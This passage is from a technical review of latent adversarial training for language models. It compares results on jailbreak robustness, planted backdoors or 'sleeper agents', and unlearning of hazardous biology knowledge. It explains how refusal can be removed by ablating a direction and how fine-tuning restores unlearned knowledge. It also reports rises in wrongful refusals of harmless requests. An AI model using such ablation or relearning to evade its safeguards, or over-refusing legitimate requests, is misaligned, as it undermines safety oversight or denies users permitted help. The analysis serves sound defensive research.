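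$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y)} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)$$

This is targeted LAT, because the attacker aims at a particular bad answer. In untargeted LAT, the attacker only tries to raise the error on the good answer. If the good answer is a refusal, an untargeted attacker succeeds when the model produces gibberish, but a targeted attacker has to make it comply. Unlike untargeted LAT, targeted LAT therefore needs examples of the bad behaviour.

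Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted version to protect against failures that developers haven't thought of. The results were clearly good for an image classifier but mixed for Llama-2 7B. They planted eight backdoors (hidden behaviours, each set off by a particular trigger) in the language model, then fine-tuned it on desirable text without the triggers. LAT removed the backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings did on one dataset, and worse on another. Some settings of both methods entrenched a backdoor.

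### One training step

Suppose the training data pairs a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. Writing $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities with the perturbation in place, Sheshadri and colleagues' attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r \mid x) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(c \mid x)\big)$$

and the model minimizes the same expression with $c$ and $r$ swapped, which is the defence loss. A training step then goes as follows:

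1. Run the request through $f$ and add a starting perturbation at the token positions of the prompt.
2. Compute how the attack loss changes with each number in $\delta$, and move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$. With a bound of 6, for example, multiply a perturbation of length 7.5 by 0.8.
3. Repeat this several times without changing the weights. The procedure is known as projected gradient descent.
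4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights to lower the defence loss.
5. Train on ordinary, benign prompts with no perturbation, then start again with new requests and a new $\delta$.

One such run, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), used 16 steps of projected gradient descent to find each perturbation, followed by four updates to a small set of added weights.

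Without the benign data, a model could lower the defence loss by refusing everything. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to reproduce good answers to benign prompts. For Llama-3, they instead penalized any divergence between its predictions on those prompts and the original model's. The second method generally worked better, probably because a strong model can get worse when it is trained to imitate answers worse than its own.

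Most of the computation goes into the attack, since every step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight search steps account for about two thirds of the computation. Working with classifiers, they searched for perturbations on a pruned copy of the model and trained only a tiny correction to the activations. This cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average but moderately reduced robustness.

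### Words, embeddings and activations

In input-space adversarial training, the attacker changes the words of the prompt, so every attack is something a user could type. But words are discrete, so the attacker can't improve a prompt in small continuous steps, and the search is slow. R2D2, an input-space method that Sheshadri and colleagues used as a baseline, needed over 700 times as many passes through the network as their LAT method did.

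Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the initial vectors $h_0$, before the first layer. It is the special case of LAT in which $f$ only looks up each token's vector. Attacking deeper in the network may help because the layers have already computed more abstract features there, so one small shift might replace many differently worded prompts.

Many perturbed activations correspond to no possible prompt, so some of the training may go into preventing failures that users could cause only by editing activations directly. Casper and colleagues weren't trying to defend against such editing. But a model that behaved well under every perturbation within the bound would also behave well on any prompt whose activations fell within it. LAT doesn't guarantee this in practice, because the search can miss the worst perturbation, and a jailbreak can move the activations much further than $\epsilon$.

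### Choosing the layers and the bound

Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 4 of Llama-2's 32 layers. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing several layers at once, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer. They settled on four evenly spaced layers, which were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments.

There is no good theory of which layers to attack, but the choice involves a tradeoff. Only the layers after a perturbation can learn to correct for it, so a late attack leaves few layers that can learn the correction. A very early attack acts on features barely more abstract than words. He and colleagues' results fit the point about late attacks, since their trained corrections worked in early and middle layers but not in very late ones.

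The bound on the perturbation is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the attacker can't bring out the bad behaviour, and LAT becomes ordinary safety training with a little noise. If it is too large, the attacker can push activations far outside their normal range, and the model learns to refuse in states it would never otherwise enter. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch. They still found the bound hard to interpret or to choose on principle, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying many values.

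A single limit on the perturbation's length also treats all directions alike, although activations naturally vary much more along some directions than others. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space to account for this when training a model to forget Harry Potter, and they also trained fewer weights. The model forgot less about Harry Potter but kept more of its general ability.

### The removal hypothesis

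Sheshadri and colleagues designed targeted LAT with the wrapper account in mind, citing Jain and colleagues' 2023 work on it. They hypothesize that LAT is better at removing the neural circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour because it attacks the model where the model represents features more abstractly.

If fine-tuning leaves a harmful capability intact and only adds a mechanism that suppresses it, a small perturbation may be enough to disable that mechanism and produce a harmful answer. Training then penalizes the answer. The attacker finds another way to bypass the mechanism, and training penalizes that too. Eventually, the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to remove the capability itself.

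Latent adversarial training may not remove the harmful capability, because its objective depends only on the model's outputs. A gate that suppresses the capability would satisfy the objective just as well, as long as no perturbation within the bound can switch it off. A large enough perturbation can also supply part of the harmful answer, because the attacker optimizes it to produce that exact text. A model's resistance to such a perturbation is therefore weak evidence about what its weights contain.

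Sheshadri and colleagues say their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that untargeted LAT concentrated Llama-2's refusal behaviour in fewer directions, which suggests that LAT changes at least the mechanism that controls whether the model refuses.

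### Harmful requests

Sheshadri and colleagues tested refusal training alone and with various additions against six kinds of attack, with three training runs per method. Their LAT models also had embedding-space training.

| Model | Training | Average attack success | Worst attack | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None added | 15.2% | 27.7% | 46.4% | 97.6% |
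| | Refusal training | 11.2% | 21.0% | 45.6% | 93.6% |
| | R2D2 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 44.1% | 93.8% |
| | Refusal + embedding-space | 1.7% | 4.3% | 44.8% | 94.4% |
| | Refusal + embedding-space + LAT | 1.1% | 2.9% | 45.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | None added | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| | Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| | Refusal + embedding-space + LAT | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

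*Results from 2024, calculated from Sheshadri and colleagues. The average and the worst case are over six attacks.*

The LAT models were the most robust, but LAT itself may have contributed little. On Llama-2, embedding-space training had already brought average attack success down to 1.7%. Adding LAT changed the success rate by more than the standard errors on only one of the six attacks, where it fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 0.622 to 0.586. No Llama-3 model had embedding-space training alone, so we can't tell what LAT added there.

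The comparison with untargeted LAT on Llama-3 is more informative. The untargeted version was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, under most attacks, and much less robust under two. Training against a specific bad behaviour therefore seems to improve robustness, though the untargeted version did less harm to general performance.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor is harder to remove with ordinary training because the model shows no bad behaviour to correct unless the trigger is present. In targeted LAT, the perturbation can take the place of the trigger if the developer has a rough idea of the bad behaviour.

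Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to respond harmfully to a secret trigger. They fine-tuned each one with DPO on general preference data, with and without LAT, then scored the responses with a reward model that gives safer responses higher scores.

| Backdoor | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO + LAT, with trigger | DPO + LAT, no trigger |
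|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

*Reward scores from 2024, from Sheshadri and colleagues.*

This is the best 2024 evidence for LAT. DPO alone helped with three of the backdoors and made one model slightly worse, but every model still scored below zero when the trigger was present. The last two DPO scores are identical to three decimal places, so one may be a copying error. With LAT, all five models improved greatly, and their MMLU scores usually fell by less than one percentage point.

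Triggers probably still had some effect on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden bad behaviour survives safety training, even after LAT. Every model scored lower with its trigger than without it, and for the fourth backdoor the gap was almost four points. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they suggest that LAT solves the problem of sleeper agents.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

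The last 2024 experiment started from an existing unlearning method, which fine-tunes a model on versions of the Harry Potter books with the distinctive details replaced by generic ones. Sheshadri and colleagues added a term that pushed the model away from the original text, and then added LAT, with an attacker that tried to make the model predict that text. GPT-4 graded the model's completions for familiarity with the books.

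Llama-2 7B's familiarity score started at 0.533. Unlearning without LAT lowered it to 0.042, and adding LAT lowered it to 0.027. The benefit was clearer when the prompt included a summary of the series, where LAT reduced the score from 0.116 to 0.039. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

Most of the forgetting therefore happened without LAT. Familiarity also measures only the model's outputs, so it can't show whether the knowledge remains in the weights. In a similar experiment on hazardous knowledge, LAT made relearning harder, but the model still recovered much of the knowledge.

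### Later tests

Other researchers have since found LAT less robust and more damaging to capabilities than the 2024 results suggested. *MixAT* (2025) tried several attacks on each request and counted the model as failing if any of them worked. The LAT version of Llama-3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released failed on 40% of requests, compared with 90% for the original model. A version that the *MixAT* researchers trained themselves with LAT failed on 67.5%. One LAT version of Zephyr-7B scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. LAT is evidently easy to get wrong, as Casper and colleagues had warned.

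LAT also increases over-refusal much more than it first appeared to. *MixAT* reports that the released model scored 63.6% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 98.0% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no change in how often Llama-3 answered harmless requests, but their requests were probably easier to recognize as harmless. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, found that targeted LAT raised wrongful refusals on another test from 10% to 38% for Llama-3 8B, and from 1.2% to 4.7% for a Mistral model.

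Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested Llama-3 8B trained with LAT on 100 harmful behaviours. Four kinds of attack each succeeded on at most 15% of them, but a fifth, which used varied and natural-sounding prompts, succeeded on 94%. They argue that adversarial training protects the model against prompts close to those used in training, and that these cover too little of natural language.

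To test this, Hu and colleagues generated many more prompts for each harmful behaviour and combined them with embedding-space perturbations. The share of behaviours that at least one attack could bring out fell to 36%, compared with 88% for the new prompts without perturbations, so both parts were necessary. A small perturbation seems to replace fewer differently worded prompts than one might have hoped.

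### Variants

Chen, Wang and colleagues blame narrow attacks rather than narrow prompts. A targeted attacker pushes the model toward one fixed answer, usually direct compliance, but real jailbreaks also get models to misbehave through role-play, code or other languages. Their attacker has no target answer. It learns many directions at an early layer and measures the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes at a deeper layer. These shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attacker maximizes its nuclear norm $\lVert C \rVert_*$, which is large when the shifts are both strong and different from one another.

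On Llama-3 8B, this reduced the average harmfulness score under a code-based attack from 22.3 to 8.3, while targeted LAT reduced it only to 19.2. Wrongful refusals rose to 20% instead of 38%, although the training data included other prompts from the same over-refusal test. In a separate experiment, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512. The paper concludes that diversity matters more than number, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it didn't include a test of 64 similar directions.

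Other variants simplify the attack. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) removes refusal features from the activations, trains the model to refuse anyway, and then corrects for over-refusal when the model is in use. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random perturbations instead of searching for effective ones. LAT can supplement other defences, though the benefit may be small. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) added LAT to circuit breaking, another method that trains on activations, and found results similar overall to circuit breaking alone, with somewhat better resistance to some prompt attacks.

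One variant of LAT uses no harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the attacker pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements about personality, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on such traits made models about as robust as LAT on harmful behaviours did, with roughly a thousandth as many examples. If this result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that LAT makes models robust to jailbreaks mainly by removing harmful knowledge, because training on personality statements could hardly have deleted a model's knowledge of how to build a bomb.

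## Whether latent adversarial training compresses, hardens or hides a concept

A model trained with LAT may keep refusing under attack because it has lost the harmful capability, or because the mechanism that blocks it has become stronger. Three hypotheses about the targeted concept cover most of the possibilities.

Under the compression hypothesis, LAT makes the model represent a concept more weakly or in fewer directions, and in the extreme case removes it. Compression helps only if it loses information, because a model could also fit the whole concept into fewer directions, which would only make the concept easier to find.

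Under both the hardening and hiding hypotheses, the concept stays intact. If LAT hardens the concept, bringing it back takes a larger change to the activations or weights than it would without LAT. If LAT hides it, it comes back as easily as after ordinary safety training.

| Test | Compression (with loss) | Hardening | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the concept | Accuracy falls towards that of a model that never learned it | Still works | Still works |
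| Geometry | The concept takes up less of the activations | The gate gets stronger, the concept doesn't change | Little changes |
| Ablating the gate | Harmful answers stay poor | Good harmful answers return | Good harmful answers return |
| Relearning | Nearly as slow as for a model that never learned it | Slower than without LAT | As fast as without LAT |

*What each hypothesis predicts.*

These predictions are about the concept, but an experiment can easily measure something else by mistake. When someone asks a model how to build a bomb, the model's knowledge of bombs, its recognition that the request is harmful and its tendency to refuse are separate. Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to write harmful answers can be separated from the ability to recognize and reason about harm. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes evidence that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still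 represents the request as harmful. LAT could compress the knowledge, the recognition or the tendency to refuse without changing the other two.

### A toy model with two weights

The following model is only an illustration, and no real network is this simple. It gives a harmful answer when this score is positive:

$$s = wc - ka$$

Here $c = 2$ is the strength of the concept in the activations, $a = 3$ is the strength of a gate feature that signals danger, and $w$ and $k$ are the weights on them. Training requires a score of at most $-1$. Suppose benign tasks also use $w$, which keeps it at 1.

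Ordinary safety training then needs $2 - 3k \le -1$, so $k = 1$ is enough. In LAT, an attacker can also move the point $(c, a)$ by a distance of up to 1. The attacker's best move raises $c$ and lowers $a$ in proportion to their weights, which adds $\sqrt{w^2 + k^2}$ to the score. Training now needs

$$2 - 3k + \sqrt{1 + k^2} \le -1$$

which gives $k = 1.64$.

Someone who fine-tunes the model can get a harmful answer by pushing $k$ below 0.67, where the score turns positive. To get there, $k$ has to fall by 0.33 after ordinary training and by 0.97 after LAT, about three times as far. But $c$ and $w$ haven't changed, so the concept is the same as before.

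Now suppose that benign tasks don't need $w$. Setting $w = 0$ and $k = 0.5$ also satisfies LAT's objective, because the score is $-1.5$ and the attacker can add only 0.5. The concept then no longer contributes to the harmful answer. Since both solutions satisfy the objective, it doesn't determine whether training results in hiding or removal.

| Solution | $w$ | $k$ | Score | Worst score under LAT's attack | Score with the gate feature deleted | Smallest weight change that makes the score positive |
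|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.28 |
| LAT, stronger gate | 1 | 1.64 | −2.92 | −1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| LAT, route removed | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.42 |

*The toy model. The last column lets the fine-tuner change both weights at once.*

Deleting the gate feature distinguishes the two LAT solutions. With the stronger gate, the score rises to 2, as it does after ordinary training. Deletion moves $a$ by 3, three times the distance LAT trained against, so there was no reason to expect LAT to protect against it.

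The last column is more surprising. The model with the stronger gate is further from giving a harmful answer than the model with no route from the concept. Resistance to weight changes is therefore poor evidence of removal by itself. (The toy model makes rebuilding the route look too easy, though. In a real network, $w$ stands for a great many weights, and setting them correctly would take training data about the concept. Lowering $k$ might take only data that discourages refusal.)

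The toy model also gives some support to the view that LAT removes capabilities. If both weights can move freely from $w = 1$ and $k = 0$, the smallest change that meets the requirement lowers $w$ to 0.54 under ordinary training and to 0.20 under LAT. A large $w$ helps the attacker, so LAT puts extra pressure on $w$ to shrink. Whether that pressure has any effect in a real model depends on how much benign tasks rely on the same weights.

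When $w = 0$, $c$ is still 2, so a probe on this layer would detect the concept at full strength, although the model can no longer use it to give a harmful answer.

### Compression of the refusal gate

The main evidence for compression comes from Abbas and colleagues, who compared three versions of Llama-2 7B. The baseline was Meta's chat model. The other two had further adversarial training, one with perturbations to the embeddings and the other, using untargeted LAT, with perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4.

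For each version, they recorded activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one from the other within each pair. They used singular value decomposition to see how few directions could account for these differences. They also computed each version's refusal direction at layer 14, deleted it from every layer and token position, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

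| Version | First component | Second component | Both | Still refused after deleting own direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 5% | 54% | 20.4% | 17–24% |
| Embedding training | 44% | 5% | 49% | 38.1% | 34–42% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% | 16.9% | 14–20% |

*Share of the variance in harmful–harmless differences, and refusal after ablation, from Abbas and colleagues.*

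LAT did concentrate the differences, but mostly because the second component grew from 5% to 20%, while the first grew by only about 5 percentage points. The second component may have little to do with refusal. If it contributed much to refusal, deleting one direction should have left more refusal in the LAT model than in the baseline, and it didn't. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets, so some of the differences may reflect style or subject.

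The paper concludes that LAT makes a model more vulnerable than the baseline to an attack using a direction computed from the model's own activations. The evidence for this is weak, because the two intervals overlap and the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The difference between LAT and embedding training is much clearer. Embedding training preserved more than twice as much refusal as LAT did, which counts somewhat against the idea that attacking deeper layers gives stronger protection.

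The most informative result may be that when the researchers swapped directions between models, the LAT model's direction worked best on all three versions. Deleting it cut refusal in the baseline to 10.8%, about half of what remained after deleting the baseline's own direction. This would be hard to explain if LAT had built an entirely new refusal mechanism. LAT seems to have made an existing one easier to isolate.

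These results measure how the model represents refusal, so even if LAT packs refusal into fewer directions, we can't infer what the model knows about bombs or pathogens. The ablation result is mild evidence that the capability survived, because removing a single direction made the LAT model stop refusing 83% of harmful requests, though an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. The experiment also couldn't show whether targeted LAT removes a concept, because it used untargeted LAT, which has no particular concept to remove.

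How developers train refusal might explain some of the compression. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights and traced its refusal direction to training on the first token of refusals. When refusals start the same way, the training gradients and the refusal features concentrate in a few dimensions. More varied openings can make refusal harder to ablate and raise the stable rank, which measures how evenly a change spreads over directions.

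We can estimate the stable rank in the Llama-2 experiment by dividing 1 by the first component's share. This gives about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the baseline and 2.3 for embedding training. The three versions' resistance to ablation followed the same order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the order fits Labunets' account. LAT compressed refusal only slightly by this measure.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* reports another change to the gate. After training against the removal of refusal features, the model's representations of harmless requests that look dangerous moved away from those of other harmless requests, to a region between harmless and harmful. Jailbreak prompts also became easier to tell apart from benign ones. The gate now responded to a wider range of requests, which would explain both the better protection and the increase in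 wrongful refusals. The study's linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with nearly 90% accuracy, but these too measure whether the model recognizes harm, not whether it has dangerous knowledge.

### Relearning after LAT

Relearning gives more direct evidence about the knowledge that LAT is supposed to remove. To test relearning, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and cybersecurity, with and without LAT. They used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent (which trains the model to predict unwanted text badly) and RMU.

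The attack trained the model on only two passages from the unwanted text, up to 20 times, and kept the best score from three checkpoints. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT had not been used and 59.9% when it had.

Two passages can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of varied biology questions, so most of the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights, even though there was no control model to prove it. This is strong evidence against complete removal. The individual results make the difference between 74.7% and 59.9% weaker evidence of some hardening than it would otherwise be.

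Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, got the opposite result. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models by editing prompts, activations and weights. Under the strongest attack on activations or weights, the RMU model rose from 26% to 57% on WMDP-Bio, while the model with RMU and LAT rose from 32% to 64%. The original scored 70%, so the recovery fractions are

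$$\frac{57 - 26}{70 - 26} = 70\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{64 - 32}{70 - 32} = 84\%$$

Here LAT made things worse.

| Study and test | Method | Original | After unlearning | After attack | Points gained | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), biology | Gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| | With LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
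| Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), cybersecurity | RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| | With LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |
| Che and colleagues (2025), biology | RMU | 70% | 26% | 57% | 31 | 70% |
| | With LAT | 70% | 32% | 64% | 32 | 84% |

*WMDP accuracy. Points gained and recovery fractions are calculated from the two studies.*

The two studies disagree less than their recovery fractions suggest. In every pair in the table, the model with LAT gained at least as many points as the model without it. With gradient ascent on biology, for instance, the LAT model gained 28.5 points and the other 25.6, although the LAT model still finished lower. (The model without LAT had already got back to its original score, so it had no room to gain more.)

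The starting scores differed. In the table's two 2024 pairs, the LAT model started 10.5 points lower than the model without LAT on biology and 4 points lower on cybersecurity, and finished 7.6 and 4 points lower. In the 2025 experiment, the LAT model started 6 points higher and finished 7 points higher. LAT seems to have changed how thoroughly the first round of training suppressed the knowledge, and the attack then raised scores by about the same amount with or without it. If so, the studies' results conflict mainly on whether adding LAT improves the initial unlearning.

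It is less clear why LAT improved unlearning in one study and not in the other. The base models differ, and LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and perturbation size, so Che and colleagues may have used worse settings. Inexperience probably isn't the reason, since three of them had also worked on the 2024 study.

The attacks also differ greatly in strength. Che and colleagues reported the most successful of many attacks on each model. They say their fine-tuning attacks use at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. A stronger attack brings every model closer to its original score, which can hide a modest advantage that would show up under a weaker attack.

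Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In 2024, the RMU models averaged 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it after relearning biology. Each average came from only three runs, and the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points. The 2025 figures come from one chosen checkpoint per method.

In the 2025 study, one step of training on 64 harmless biology papers raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. This leaves little doubt that most of the study's models still had the knowledge after unlearning.

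### Two further tests

A fairer comparison would start from models that had unlearned equally well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They applied NPO, an unlearning method, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which left accuracy on WMDP at 27% without LAT and 28% with it. They then fine-tuned both models on six unrelated tasks, such as grade-school mathematics and judging the sentiment of film reviews.

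Averaged over three points during this training, accuracy on the unlearned questions rose to 39% without LAT and 36% with it. The original model scored 72%, so the recovery fractions are about 27% and 18%. The model with LAT recovered less on all six tasks, none of which could have taught it much biology. This is the best evidence that LAT hardens a model against weight changes, but the difference is small and comes from comparing one model with LAT to one without. Two methods designed to survive later fine-tuning held accuracy to 30%.

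LAT did not protect against relearning in Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. They used RMU, with and without LAT, to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then trained it on 100 samples of the forgotten text. Within 50 steps, the score for reproducing the books word for word rose from 0.4 to 91.9 without LAT and from 1.0 to 93.9 with it. The final scores for knowledge of the books were also close, at 47.8 without LAT and 49.3 with it.

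This attack is weaker evidence of what remained in the weights, because the training text could have taught the model the wording again. Although LAT didn't make the unlearning last, it preserved much more of the related knowledge the model was supposed to keep. After unlearning, the LAT model scored 46.4 on that knowledge, compared with 14.9 for RMU alone.

### Why activation training doesn't carry over to weights

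A few steps of fine-tuning can overcome the defenses of a model trained to withstand attacks on its activations. This may seem odd, because fine-tuning also changes activations.

Some weight edits have the same effect as the perturbations LAT trains against. Suppose LAT perturbs the activation $h$ at one layer, and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the network. Adding a vector $b$ to that layer's bias, which is the same for every input, changes the output from $g_\theta(h)$ to $g_\theta(h + b)$. LAT has trained the model to behave well under this shift if $b$ is no longer than the bound on LAT's perturbations. Edits to earlier layers also shift $h$, but the shift varies from prompt to prompt.

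An edit to a later layer changes the function itself, from $g_\theta$ to $g_{\theta + \Delta\theta}$. LAT's objective does not constrain how the new function behaves, even at the original $h$. In the toy model, lowering $k$ is such an edit, because it leaves $c$ and $a$ unchanged but changes how the model uses them.

A small weight edit can also have a large effect when activations are large. In the toy model, lowering $k$ by 1 raises the score by 3, because $a = 3$. After LAT, lowering $a$ by 1 raises the score by only 1.64. A seemingly strict bound on activation changes can therefore correspond to a very small change in weights.

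How much of the network LAT leaves exposed depends on which layers it perturbs. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results with RMU by perturbing the activations just before the layer that RMU acts on. Che and colleagues' settings for RMU with LAT list layers 5, 6 and 7 out of 32. Most of the network comes after those layers, and fine-tuning can change all of it. Perturbing several layers should help, since an edit at layer 20 shifts the activations at layer 24. But fine-tuning can still exceed the bound on LAT's perturbations by taking more steps, and it affects every token position, whereas targeted LAT perturbs only the prompt.

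If this explanation is right, training against perturbed weights should protect better against relearning. Wang and colleagues found that it did. Fine-tuning on 60 examples of the unwanted text raised an RMU model's accuracy by 32 percentage points, but by only 6 when the unlearning had also trained the model to withstand small, harmful changes to its weights.

The two kinds of robustness aren't fully separate, however. Yan and colleagues trained for both and then left out one at a time. After 100 steps of relearning, the full method scored 6.8 for reproducing the books, compared with 16.7 without the weight training and 11.1 without the activation training, so both helped. On knowledge of the books, leaving out the activation training raised the score from 33.0 to 41.0, while leaving out the weight training made almost no difference. Their activation training used a classifier of harmful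 content, not LAT, but the result suggests that activation training may sometimes slow relearning.

The geometry of the change may matter as well. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that relearning quickly reverses those shifts. In a simplified theory, the share of the shift along direction $k$ that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is roughly

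$$1 - e^{-\gamma \sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $\gamma$ is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the shift along one direction, it will have reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

If LAT compresses its changes into a few dominant directions, they may be easier to undo. Nobody has tested this for LAT. The components that Abbas and colleagues measured describe differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and may not match the directions that matter for forgotten biology knowledge.

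### Looking for the concept itself

The obvious experiment is to probe a model for the targeted knowledge before and after LAT. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The closest is *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which probed for the knowledge itself after several kinds of unlearning, but not after LAT.

A probe for this purpose has to write out an answer, not just choose between four options. The researchers trained a new output layer on the activations at each depth, using 80% of the questions about the forgotten material, and tested it on the rest. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model that had unlearned the answer with NPO generated 2004, but the probe on layer 28 of the same model produced the correct year, 2005.

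The choice of probe matters most for RMU. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the three methods compared on WMDP-Bio (31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5%), and linear probes had suggested that its activations held little hazardous knowledge. Yet the new probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the others. Someone who ran only linear probes on a model trained with RMU and LAT could easily mistake a poor result for evidence of compression.

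These probes also have a weakness, which is that they could learn some of the material from their training questions, especially in a test with about 20 questions on each invented author. An output layer has a weight connecting each activation value to each vocabulary token, so training one is close to fine-tuning the model's last layer. Training the same probe on a model that had never seen the material would show how much the probe learns this way.

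Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model's outputs and activations can come apart completely. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $R$ the last hidden activation, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Suppose that moving $R$ along some direction changes every token's score by nearly the same amount, with differences of at most about $\varepsilon$. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the movement hardly shows in the output. Under some assumptions about noise, they show that

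$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average position along that direction for each value of $S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. The output layer alone sets $\varepsilon$, and the earlier layers set the quantities on the right. The output can therefore reveal nothing while the activations reveal a great deal.

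This is a more general version of the toy model with $w = 0$ and $c = 2$. It proves that such a model can exist but doesn't show whether LAT tends to produce one.

### How the hypotheses fare

Hiding best explains the results of the knowledge experiments, at least for the unlearning methods that researchers have combined with LAT. Two passages or a few dozen training steps restore too much of the knowledge for the weights to have lost most of it. But LAT does more than hide a concept, since LAT models resist many prompts and planted triggers better than ordinary safety-trained models do.

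That resistance is evidence that LAT hardens a concept, but mainly against changes to prompts and activations. The evidence for hardening against fine-tuning consists of a difference of about three percentage points in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 2024 results that mostly reflect a lower starting score. A small effect is plausible because some weight edits act like the shifts that LAT trains against, but nobody releasing a model's weights should rely on it.

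The evidence for compression covers only the refusal gate in one 2023 model, under a version of LAT that targeted no concept. Partial compression of the knowledge itself is also possible, because a model could lose a fifth of what it knew about a subject and still relearn most of the rest quickly. To test this, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without LAT to the same test score, along with a third model that had never learned the subject. They would run both probes and relearning tests on facts kept out of the new training data. If LAT compresses the concept, the LAT model should be measurably closer to the third model on both tests than the model trained without LAT.

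## Methods that leave less to relearn

The natural standard for removal is a model that never learned the subject. Distilling into random weights came close to that standard in small models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a more direct method with larger models, keeping the subject out of the pretraining data.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. To build the filters, they used an existing language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio covers. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% from a final phase on higher-quality text, and it did not appear to harm the models'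 other abilities.

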